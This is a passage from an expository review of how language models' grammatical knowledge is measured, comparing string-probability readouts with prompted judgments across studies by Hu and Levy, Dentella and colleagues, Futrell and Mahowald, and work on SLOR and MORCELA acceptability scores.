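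A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested how reordering the answer options affected models' answers. Written answers were more stable than first-token choices in the models where the two often disagreed. For Mistral-7B, where they disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, the two were equally stable.

The problem persists in newer models. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid option letter for only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Even a valid letter can mislead, since the "A" in "A possible answer could be C" is an article. They wrote the opening of the reply for the model, ending in "my answer is:", and measured the probabilities after that. This raised the share of valid letters to 99.3% and accuracy,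 based on the four letters alone, from 63.1% to 68.4%. Even without the added opening, the letters' probabilities evidently carried a good deal of information when the model was about to write something else. For Phi-4-14B, the method raised the share of valid letters from 10.7% to only 41.2%.

Song and colleagues likewise end their prompts with "My answer is" to meet the objection from *My Answer is C*. But a fixed opening does not remove order bias. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict how people with given backgrounds would answer political surveys. They reversed the order of the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured how well each model's answers agreed across the versions (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.32 with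 "My answer is" added. It was 0.74 when the model had to write out one of the valid options, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own reply. A researcher who relies on first-token probabilities therefore needs to use a fixed opening and also average over option orders.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering need to be scored differently, because their first token may have little to do with the verdict. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma4-31B-it gave one opening token a probability of 0.995 on math problems, yet forcing it to start with a different token hardly changed its accuracy. Ahnert and colleagues measure such models at the first token after the reasoning. By then the reasoning may already have stated a conclusion, and then the probability mostly reflects how likely the model is to repeat it.

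## The two methods compared on the same sentences

By 2023, some researchers were drawing conclusions about models' knowledge of language from prompts alone. Hu and Levy tested whether this was justified by giving six models the same items twice, once as bare text to measure the probabilities the models assigned and once inside a prompt. The first of their four tasks is next-word prediction, which pretraining teaches most directly, and the other three are progressively less similar to it.

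### Six models and four tasks

Three of the models are the OpenAI models from the first section: text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The other three are Flan-T5 models with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. They were first trained to fill in missing stretches of text, then trained further on a large collection of instructions. So text-curie-001 was the only one of the six that was essentially a plain text predictor. To score whole sentences with Flan-T5, Hu and Levy used a version of the pseudo-log-likelihood that masks one word at a time.

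For every task they wrote three prompts to set against the readout. One item in the first task is the fragment "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", whose actual last word is "wings". Hu and Levy presented it in these ways:

| Method | What the model receives before it predicts "wings" |
|---|---|
| Readout | The fragment alone |
| Simple question | "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?", then the fragment |
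| Instruction | "You are a helpful writing assistant", a request to name the most likely next word, then the fragment |
| Complex question | "Here is the beginning of an English sentence:", the fragment, then "What is the best next word? Answer:" |

Hu and Levy rank the simple question as closest to the readout and the complex question as furthest from it. In both the simple question and the instruction, the reply comes right after the fragment, so a model could do well just by continuing the sentence. In the complex question, other words come between the fragment and the reply.

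The last-word task had two sets of items. The first contained 384 simple factual sentences about familiar things such as butterflies and accordions. These had been public since 2018, so the models might have seen them in training. Hu and Levy therefore added 222 items from American news articles of March 20 to 26, 2023, each consisting of a headline and the article's first sentence without its last word. The models are very unlikely to have seen these articles, because the OpenAI models' training text ended by June 2021 and the Flan-T5 models came out in 2022. The score is the log probability of the actual last word.

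The second task tested knowledge of plausible events with 395 pairs. After "The archer released the", for example, a model should prefer "arrow" to "interview". One method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two words after the fragment alone. In the other, the model is given both words in a prompt and asked which is more likely. Hu and Levy averaged the prompted results over both orders of the words.

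The last two tasks used the same grammar pairs, 345 from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP. One pair is "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the third task, a yes/no judgment, the model saw one sentence and a question such as "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" In the fourth, a forced choice, it saw both sentences, numbered, and the question "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The readout is the same for both tasks because it compares the probabilities of the two whole sentences.

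SyntaxGym's items were not designed for comparing whole sentences, so Hu and Levy joined each item's regions into full sentences and made a separate pair for each comparison the item requires. This removes SyntaxGym's cross-check, because a model can now get credit for some of an item's comparisons without passing them all.

### Which method scored higher

The readout gave the best score in nearly every comparison. Hu and Levy plot the English accuracies as bars without printing the values, but they name the exceptions, none of which involves grammar. The smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best with the instruction. The largest did relatively well on last words with the complex question, and so did the two davinci models when choosing the plausible word.

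On two of the tasks, the scoring favors the readout, so the size of its advantage is hard to interpret. In the last-word task, a model that took the question literally would put nearly all its probability on the most likely word. Suppose that after a fragment, a model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, and the actual sentence ended with the second word. The readout scores log 0.3, or −1.2. A literal answer might give the second word a probability of only 0.01, which scores −4.6, even though the model answered the question correctly. The literal answer scores lower because Hu and Levy define a perfect report as one that reproduces the original probabilities.

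In the yes/no task, the readout only has to rank two sentences, while the prompted judgment has to be right about each sentence separately. Hu and Levy scored the prompts by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good sentences accepted + share of bad sentences rejected)

A model accepts a sentence if it gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". A badly placed cut-off between the two answers can lower the score on this task, but not the readout's score. A gap between the scores may come from a bias toward one answer as well as from a failure to apply grammatical knowledge.

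The forced choice is a fairer comparison, since both methods rank the same two sentences and neither needs a cut-off. The readout still did better in English. Prompted accuracy was higher in the forced choice than in the yes/no task for every model that performed above chance, and Hu and Levy conclude that minimal pairs help reveal what models have learned. Having both sentences in the prompt may make the contrast easier to detect, or the improvement may come entirely from removing the cut-off. Comparing the probability of "Yes" for the two sentences in each pair, as Song and colleagues later did with their single-sentence prompts, would separate these explanations. Hu and Levy calculated the necessary differences in log probability, but used them to measure agreement between the methods rather than accuracy.

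The study also has too few items per construction to establish a gap between the two methods for any single one, though it has enough to compare them across English grammar as a whole. It uses 15 items from each of 23 SyntaxGym test sets and 30 from each of 13 BLiMP categories. With 30 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction.

### How closely the two methods agree

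Two methods can score equally well even if different items are easy for each, so Hu and Levy also compared the size of each model's preferences across methods. For the readout on a grammar pair, the preference is the log probability of the good sentence minus that of the bad one. For the forced choice, it is the same difference, taken between the two numbered replies. For the yes/no judgment, it is the difference in the log probability of "Yes" between the two sentences. In the last-word task, they compared the log probabilities of the actual word.

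They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. Suppose the good sentence scores higher by 1, 5 and 10 on three pairs with a readout, and by 4, 2 and 3 with a prompt. Both methods pick the good sentence every time, but the correlation between their score differences is −0.44.

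Averaged over the six models, the correlations between readout and prompt were:

| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Choosing the plausible word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Yes/no judgment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Forced choice | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Hu and Levy conclude that agreement gets weaker as either the task or the prompt moves away from next-word prediction. The two word tasks fit this description best. The largest drop was in text-curie-001, whose correlation on last words fell from 0.95 with the simple question to 0.43 with the complex one. With the simple question, the model may well have been continuing the sentence, as a plain text predictor would, without using the question. If so, the 0.95 correlation does not show that it could report its own probabilities.

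The wording of the prompt made almost no difference in the grammar tasks. This may be because all three prompts end with a request to reply "Yes" or "No", or "1" or "2", so the model cannot answer even the simple question by just continuing the sentence being judged.

The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the correlations for the simple question:

| Model | Last word | Plausible word | Yes/no judgment | Forced choice |
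|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 80 million | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| text-curie-001 | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the forced-choice task, agreement averages 0.23 across all six models because it is low for the smallest Flan-T5 model and text-curie-001. The other four models average 0.43, nearly as high as their 0.47 on plausible words. Their agreement is clearly lower only in the yes/no task, at 0.29. For these four models, the form of the question seems to matter more than whether it concerns a word or a whole sentence.

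The smallest Flan-T5 model has a negative correlation in the forced choice, meaning that its replies tended to favor the good sentence less when its probabilities favored it more. Its answers must have come from something other than a report of those probabilities. On both word tasks, the same model's replies match its probabilities well, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the mismatch.

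Even a correlation of 0.43 is modest. It means that differences in the readout account for about 18% (0.43 squared) of the variation in the prompted preferences. Some of the mismatch arises because the readout also reflects how well the remaining words of a sentence fit. A good judge of grammar should ignore that, so this part of the mismatch is not a failure to report.

### What a failed prompt can prove

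A model that fails a prompt may still have the relevant knowledge, and a higher score by readout than by prompt on the same pairs is evidence that it does. If a model scored 90% by readout and 70% by forced choice, its probabilities would be right and its replies wrong on at least 20% of the pairs. Some of those readout hits might reflect luck or something other than grammar, but a gap that holds up over hundreds of controlled pairs is hard to explain that way. A researcher who only prompted the model would miss this evidence.

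This supports Hu and Levy's warning about negative results from prompts, but it does not show that any particular failure is a failure to report what the model knows. If a model gives wrong answers about a rare construction, their average results are not evidence that it knows that construction. Someone has to run the readout on the construction itself, and if that also fails, the case that the model lacks the knowledge becomes stronger. Hu and Levy's proposal to treat the two methods as competence and performance goes further and is more disputed, as the next section explains.

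Hu and Levy also do not want researchers to give up prompting. Some questions, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed, are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities. Prompts also let linguists and psychologists test models without needing much technical skill.

Hu and Levy tried only three types of prompt, and all their grammar prompts asked about a "good" or "better" sentence of English, not a grammatical one. They also gave the models no worked examples. Two or three could show a model what "good" means and how to reply, without teaching it much grammar. If prompting then did as well as the probabilities, that would be strong evidence that the models had the knowledge but had failed to apply it to the question. Hu and Levy left examples out for lack of space and because many evaluations at the time did not use them.

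Hu and Levy also tested a narrow selection of models, none of them chat models. A later section covers how the gap changes in larger and more heavily tuned models. They warn that others may be unable to reproduce the OpenAI results because the company controls access to those models. The Flan-T5 results do not have this problem.

### The same test in Mandarin

Hu and Levy tested only English in the first version of their study, *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*. For the version they published in December 2023, they added a preliminary check in Mandarin Chinese with one model, text-davinci-003. A native speaker translated the prompts. The last-word task used recent news articles, while the yes/no judgment and the forced choice used an existing set of minimal pairs covering both meaning and syntax.

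Most of the English results held up. The two methods again gave different scores, the readout was best at predicting the last word, and the model did better when it saw both sentences of a pair. But in the forced choice the prompts did better than the readout, reversing the English result. Hu and Levy report an accuracy of 0.6 for the readout and 0.8 for each of the three prompts. A researcher who relied on the readout alone would have concluded that the model was not much better than chance on these pairs.

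Hu and Levy suggest that the model handled bare Chinese sentences poorly because OpenAI had optimized it for English. The prompts put more Chinese text in front of each sentence, which may have helped. Hu and Levy do not report a test of this explanation, but it would be easy to place neutral Chinese text before each sentence and compute the readout again. If accuracy rose to 0.8, that would mean the original readout was low only because the sentences lacked context. If it stayed at 0.6, that would mean the model used knowledge in its prompted answers that its string probabilities do not reflect.

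## The dispute over models' grammaticality judgments

In December 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada's *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* used only prompts and found that three OpenAI models could barely distinguish grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, while people did much better on the same sentences. Hu and Levy, who had already warned about failed prompts, then worked with Mahowald and others to test the sentences in other ways. Their paper, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion. The two groups disagree about what counts as a fair test, and about whether a model that judges sentences badly can still have learned the grammar.

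### Eighty sentences, ten times each

Dentella and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT between November 2022 and February 2023. They used 80 sentences from eight constructions, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each. Each prompt consisted of the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and one sentence. They presented every sentence ten times, in random order, and collected 800 judgments per model.

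Many of the ungrammatical sentences are easy to take for grammatical ones. These are four of them:

| Construction | Ungrammatical sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphora | The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves … | "Themselves" has to refer to the foreman, who is one person |
| Comparatives | Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did. | "More couples" needs another group to compare with, not one person |
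| Negative polarity items | The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism for a bad trial. | "Ever" needs a negative word, but "no" is shut away inside the clause about businessmen |
| Order of adverbs | Gary still perhaps drives to work. | "Perhaps" should come before "still" |

The sentences in another set, center embedding, have one clause inside another and are missing a verb. The earlier example about the rat would become "The rat that the cat that the dog chased died", which has three subjects but only two verbs.

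For comparison, 80 native speakers of English judged the same sentences, ten for each construction. They read the same question and pressed C for correct or N for not correct.

Dentella and colleagues print each model's overall accuracy and its share of "yes" replies, and show accuracy on good and bad sentences only in a chart. Since half of the sentences are good, the two printed figures are enough to work out the rest:

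| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" replies | Good sentences accepted | Bad sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

The three models differed mainly in how often they replied "yes". Text-davinci-003 was the most accurate on grammatical sentences and the least accurate on ungrammatical ones. None of the models beat guessing on ungrammatical sentences overall. As a group, they beat it only on plural attraction (agreement errors such as "The key to the cabinets are"). People did not differ reliably from the models on grammatical sentences but were far better at rejecting ungrammatical ones.

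A model that separates good sentences from bad can still say yes too often if its cut-off is badly placed, so a yes bias alone is weak evidence that a model can't tell them apart. Dentella and colleagues also computed d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use to measure how well a judge separates two kinds of item regardless of bias. A judge who accepts good and bad sentences equally often scores 0, and one who accepts 90% of the good and 10% of the bad scores about 2.6. The models scored about 0.6, so their replies carried little information about grammaticality even after accounting for bias.

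### Wavering answers

The models also gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. On average, the less frequent answer to a sentence appeared 1.84 times in ten. Dentella and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were not applying any consistent strategy, right or wrong. People changed their answers less on the ungrammatical sentences and, unlike the models, became more consistent as the sentences were repeated.

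This part of the evidence is weak. The models ran at their default settings, which make the choice of words partly random. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.82 every time would still answer "no" about 18% of the time. Answers can therefore vary this much even if the model processes the sentence the same way each time, and a researcher could remove the variation by turning the randomness off. Dentella and colleagues object that randomness should affect only the phrasing of an answer, never its truth. That is a reasonable demand on a tool that people consult, but it has little bearing on what the tool has learned about grammar.

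The models' inconsistent answers did not cause their low accuracy either. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%. Accuracy rose on grammatical sentences and fell on ungrammatical ones, because random "no" answers had been hiding some of the models' bias toward "yes".

### The re-analysis

Hu and colleagues argue that the question tests both a model's grammar and its ability to interpret the phrase "grammatically correct". To test grammar alone, they paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the feature at issue, and compared the total probabilities that the two davinci models gave to the sentences in each pair. They could not pair the original sentences with each other because the good and bad examples of a construction mostly had different words.

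The grammatical sentence won in all or nearly all pairs for seven of the eight constructions. The exception was center embedding, where people did badly too. Hu and colleagues plot the models' accuracy for each construction without printing the values, but they give some figures for people:

| Construction | People's judgments | Probability readout |
|---|---|---|
| Center embedding | Matched the labels 47.1% of the time | Clearly below the other constructions |
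| Order of adverbs | 43% acceptance of sentences like the one about Gary | At or near 100% |
| Anaphora | Some people followed the labels, others accepted every sentence | At or near 100% |
| Intrusive resumption | Followed the labels closely | At or near 100% |

Intrusive resumption is an extra pronoun where English wants a gap, as in "the book that I read it".

Dentella and colleagues attributed people's errors to tiredness, distraction and some variation between speakers. Hu and colleagues think variation between speakers explains more of the errors. The people who accepted all the anaphora sentences may use "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers do. A model that accepted the sentence about the foreman would then be marked wrong even though it agreed with some of the human participants.

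They therefore also compared the readout with people's actual responses. Across sentences, they correlated each sentence's surprisal minus its counterpart's with the proportion of people's judgments that accepted the sentence. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, so people tended to accept a sentence more often when its surprisal was lower relative to its counterpart's. The readout accounts for roughly half of the variation in people's acceptance.

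The correlation is weaker evidence of human-like judgment than it appears. Half of the sentences are good and half are bad, people mostly accept the good ones, and the readout mostly favors them. Any method that separated the two groups would correlate strongly with acceptance, even if it could not distinguish the bad sentences people find tolerable from the other bad ones. Correlations within the good sentences and within the bad ones would be a better test, but Hu and colleagues do not report them.

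Finally, Hu and colleagues prompted models again, using the instruction that people had seen in the original experiment, to respond with C or N. The models in that experiment had been free to write anything. With the new instruction, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 no longer showed a yes bias, but text-davinci-002 still did. Both davinci models stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels more often than people did.

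The result for text-davinci-003 is the most informative. Removing its bias did not uncover good judgments, which fits the low d′ in the original data, yet its probabilities favored the right sentence in nearly all the pairs. This appears to be a failure of report, in which the model had the relevant knowledge but its answers did not reflect it. Hu and colleagues report only judgments for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so there is no such comparison for those models.

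### The same-test argument

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that Hu and colleagues had not re-evaluated the models, because they had changed the test. The original experiment required a judgment on one sentence, but the new one compared two, and more than half of its sentences were new. They argued that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, and that nobody needs a second sentence to decide which, as the people in the experiment had shown. In their view, a model that can tell good sentences from bad only when given a matched counterpart already differs from a person.

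They then applied the single-sentence test to the probabilities. The best possible cut-off on surprisal classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, nearly the same as with prompting. The next section discusses whether a single cut-off should be expected to work.

These figures do show a gap in the re-analysis. Hu and colleagues switched from replies to probabilities and from single sentences to pairs at the same time, so either change could explain the jump to near-perfect scores. Prompting the davinci models to choose between the two sentences of each pair would have separated the two effects, but neither group did this. Hu and Levy had done it with the same two models on other English sentences, and reading the probabilities directly still scored higher than prompting. Pairing is therefore unlikely to account for the whole improvement,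 though nobody in this exchange measured how much it contributed.

The claim that people need no comparison is also less secure than it sounds. Each person in the original experiment judged only one construction, seeing the same ten sentences ten times each, half of them grammatical and half ungrammatical. Someone who had just read several sentences with "themselves" could compare them from memory, and people's accuracy did rise with repetition. The models received all eight constructions mixed together. People clearly did not need sentences paired word for word, but a better test of whether they needed any comparison would have each person judge each construction once.

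Dentella and colleagues also excluded 14 people who got simple control sentences wrong, such as "Red is new door the", but applied no similar check to the models. Screening people this way is normal, since volunteers may not be paying attention. But it meant that everyone left in the human group had shown they understood the question, and Hu and colleagues doubt that the models understood it.

Leivada and colleagues make two further complaints. The first is that the claim of human-like ability rests on comparing people's judgments with models' probabilities, although Hu and Levy had insisted that prompted judgments and probabilities are different things. The criticism is accurate, but a correlation between two different measures is still informative. Psychologists, for example, routinely use a model's surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word. Such a correlation shows that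 one measure predicts the other, but not whether people and models reach their preferences in the same way.

The other complaint concerns the new prompts. One model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues scored this as a "C", although the reply is clearly not a judgment of grammaticality. The problem has a limited effect on the results. Counting such replies as errors lowers the scores of the davinci models, but these were already near chance, and the three critics accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better. They suspect that the newer models may have been trained on the test sentences, which had been online for some time.

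### Newer models

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) had meanwhile tested newer models themselves in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*. They used four of the eight constructions (anaphora, center embedding, comparatives and negative polarity items), chosen because they had been hard for some of the earlier models. In September 2023 they gave the 40 sentences to Google's Bard and to ChatGPT running GPT-4, ten times each, and compared the answers with the earlier results for people and for ChatGPT running GPT-3.5.

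GPT-4 was right 80% of the time and people 76%. It accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, so it must have rejected about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. It was the only one of the three models to beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. When a sentence was presented again, GPT-4 changed its answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people.

By the standard of the same-test argument, GPT-4 passed. It judged each sentence alone, with no counterpart for comparison, and scored slightly higher than people. Dentella and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models are still not sensitive to grammaticality in the way people are, because GPT-4's lead came entirely from the good sentences. The results are consistent with this conclusion, but it is much narrower than the 2023 claim that models could not tell good sentences from bad. In this test GPT-4 could tell them apart, though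 its pattern of errors differed from people's.

Dentella and colleagues wanted to test the effect of model size, but their study cannot isolate it because the three models also differ in training text and tuning. Bard was not reliably different from GPT-3.5. As they acknowledge, the test materials were public before they ran Bard and GPT-4, so those two models may have seen them in training. New sentences of the same types would have avoided this problem.

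In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) tried to get around the objection that judging grammar requires knowing the word "grammatical". In a separate experiment, they asked seven models and 400 people questions about short texts. In one text, John deceives Mary and Lucy is deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. As a group, the models performed at chance. GPT-4 did best, at 83%, and 51 of the people made no errors. The models did better when they had to answer in one word than when they could write freely, while people did equally well either way.

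These questions contain no grammatical terms, so ignorance of such terms cannot explain the failures. But the test scores written replies and does not measure the probabilities the models assign to the same contrasts. It is evidence that the models of the time were unreliable at answering simple questions about who did what, though it leaves open whether their probabilities contained that information.

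Murphy, who worked on that study, is also among the critics in a more recent debate. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models learn real linguistic structure but do not replace linguistic theory. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries, including one in which Murphy and colleagues maintain that models capture statistical regularities but miss fundamental principles of language. They cite prompted tests as evidence.

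In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald pick out one of those prompts. The prompt introduces an invented word, "glart", which can mean a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing, and asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer, because the prompt does not specify whether the verb takes an object, or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. They acknowledge that the example is extreme. When they tried it on recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had wanted, and added that the answer might differ if the verb's subject and object were the reverse of those of "please". A single prompt is not proper evidence, as they recognize, but the result suggests that failures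 on such prompts soon become outdated.

### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance underlies the dispute over methods. A tired person who says "the keys to the cabinet is" still knows how agreement works. Linguists can say this because they have independent evidence. The same person gets agreement right when rested and will correct the slip if someone points it out.

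Dentella and colleagues do not accept this excuse for models. Models do not get tired or distracted, so in their 2023 study they expected a model's judgments to be at least as stable as a person's. If nothing interferes with a model's use of what it knows, its behavior is its competence, and a wrong judgment shows missing knowledge. They were arguing against the claim, made most boldly by Steven Piantadosi, that language models can serve as theories of human language. Katzir's *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023) is a direct reply to Piantadosi.

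The argument's weak step is inferring that models face no obstacles because they don't get tired. A model may lack human limitations but have others, such as a poor grasp of the instruction or a strong bias toward "yes". *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Firestone with the point that performance on a task may not reveal competence, because of how experimenters give the task to people and to machines. For example, the new prompts removed text-davinci-003's bias toward "yes" just by changing the answer format.

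Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the question. They replied that the interface shows a warning when a model cannot handle a request, and none appeared. This is weak evidence, since a model can misprocess a question and still answer with a fluent "yes". Their better reply, about the burden of proof, was that if critics may dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like language.

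Blaming a model's wrong judgments on the question would be a serious problem if that explanation could never be ruled out, but it can be tested. If the question is the obstacle, the model's probabilities should be correct on the same contrasts, and clearer instructions should improve its judgments. If both predictions fail, the question can't explain the errors. For the davinci models, the first prediction held in seven of eight constructions. The second largely failed. The new instruction removed the yes bias of text-davinci-003 but not that of text-davinci-002, and the accuracy of both stayed near chance.

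Hu and Levy's own proposal, that a model's string probabilities are its competence and its replies to prompts are its performance, has a different problem. Performance can fall short of competence but should not exceed it, because speakers cannot display knowledge they lack. Yet in the Mandarin forced-choice task, text-davinci-003 did better when prompted than when measured by its string probabilities. Either the model had knowledge that its string probabilities did not reflect, or those probabilities were themselves an imperfect performance.

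Futrell and Mahowald take a position closer to the second of these. Their target article treats string probabilities as behavioral data, much like reading times or acceptability judgments in people. Grammar is one of several influences on such data, so researchers have to infer the underlying knowledge from controlled comparisons. On this account, neither method gives privileged access to the model's competence. The case for using string probabilities is then practical, since fewer other factors affect a comparison within a well-made minimal pair than affect a stated judgment.

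Futrell and Mahowald also reject a theoretical argument that closes Dentella and colleagues' 2023 study. Chomsky held that a sentence's grammaticality depends neither on its appearing in a body of text nor on its probability. Dentella and colleagues reasoned that language models cannot master grammaticality because they learn from text and work with probabilities. Futrell and Mahowald answer that the conclusion does not follow, because a system can learn from strings and come to represent something more abstract. People learn language from sound without being limited to patterns of sound. Whether a given model has learned such an abstract representation is an empirical question.

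In their reply to the commentaries, they suggest that a model may answer explicit questions about grammar using an entirely different system from the one it uses to write ordinary text. If so, neither the failures that Dentella and colleagues recorded nor the successes of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 reveal much about the grammar behind a model's fluent writing. Hu and colleagues, including Mahowald, had counted those successes as evidence of human-like grammatical generalization.

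## What besides grammar changes a sentence's probability

Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" breaks no rule of English, but hardly anyone has a reason to write it. When Chomsky introduced it, he predicted that ranking word sequences of the same length by how closely they statistically resemble English would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list. If he was right, a low probability is not evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical, and it is unsurprising that Leivada and colleagues found no cut-off that worked on the davinci models. Whether the lack of a cut-off still counts against those models depends on what else affects a sentence's probability, and by how much.

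### Length and word frequency

Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so long sentences are less probable than short ones. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that joining two acceptable sentences with "and" often produces another acceptable sentence, but its probability may be little more than the product of the two originals' probabilities. Rare words also lower a sentence's probability. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable.

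Lau and colleagues wanted to predict people's acceptability ratings from a model's probabilities, so they tried several formulas for canceling out length and word frequency. The best of those that use the probability of the whole sentence was the *syntactic log-odds ratio*, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein had proposed in 2012 for a different task:

SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / number of words in s

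P(s) is the string probability. Pᵤ(s) is the product of the words' overall frequencies in a large body of text, which ignores their order and context. Suppose that after "I saw a", a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.002 and "yak" a probability of 0.00001. The yak sentence is 200 times less probable. But if "cat" makes up 0.00004 of all words and "yak" 0.0000002, each word is 50 times as likely in this position as in text generally, so the two sentences get the same SLOR.

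Dividing by length also makes a cut-off possible in principle, because infinitely many sentences could exceed a cut-off on SLOR, while only finitely many can exceed one on total probability.

To get sentences of varying quality, Lau and colleagues had a program translate text into another language and back, which introduced errors. They also used 133 examples from a syntax textbook, after removing those that were odd in meaning. They collected an average of 12 to 16 ratings per sentence and correlated the average rating with each model's scores. These are the results for a recurrent neural network trained on about 100 million words. The last column shows the correlation between one randomly chosen person's rating of each sentence and the average of the other people's ratings.

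| Sentences | Total log probability | Log probability per word | SLOR | One person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Syntax textbook | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

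SLOR helped with every set of translated sentences, and in Russian it came close to the agreement between one person and the rest. On the textbook sentences it did worse than no correction. Lau and colleagues suspect that these examples are different because they are short and usually go wrong at a single word. A 2-gram model, which uses only the previous word as context, reached 0.51 on them when each sentence was scored only by its least expected word, adjusted for that word's frequency. The 2019 study *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* also found that SLOR did not perform well with its models.

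### How much to correct

SLOR always subtracts the full effect of word frequency and always divides by length, whatever the model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced these fixed corrections with two adjustable numbers, β and γ, in a formula they call MORCELA:

score(s) = (log P(s) − β × log Pᵤ(s) + γ) / number of tokens in s

When β is 1 and γ is 0, this score equals SLOR. A β below 1 means SLOR corrects too much for frequency. A positive γ means it corrects too much for length, since γ divided by length adds more to the scores of short sentences. For example, if γ is 11.6, a five-token sentence gains 2.3 and a twenty-token sentence gains 0.6.

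Tjuatja and colleagues estimated both numbers from people's ratings of 1,450 sentences, taken from minimal pairs in a linguistics journal. They fitted the formula to four fifths of the sentences at a time and tested it on the rest. The models came from two open families, Pythia and OPT, and these four are typical:

| Model | Parameters | β | γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.89 | 8.2 | 0.38 |
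| Pythia | 410 million | 0.76 | 11.0 | 0.61 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.65 | 11.6 | 0.66 |
| OPT | 30 billion | 0.61 | 14.2 | 0.65 |

For the largest Pythia model, the correlations with participants' ratings were roughly 0.66 for MORCELA, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.33 for total log probability. Ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.86, well above MORCELA's result.

Most of the improvement came from γ. Adjusting β alone hardly helped, which suggests that dividing by length was the main problem. The same problem may have affected Lau and colleagues' textbook examples, where dividing by length alone cut the correlation from 0.32 to 0.17. One likely reason is that a model predicts later words better because it has more context, so long sentences tend to have higher averages.

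β falls in larger models for a different reason. A model that uses context well already gives a rare word a decent probability where it is predictable, such as "yak" after "The Tibetan herder loaded the bags onto his", so subtracting the word's full rarity overcompensates. Tjuatja and colleagues checked this on about 100 million tokens of text and found that the Pythia models that predicted rare tokens better generally had a lower β and a higher correlation with people's ratings.

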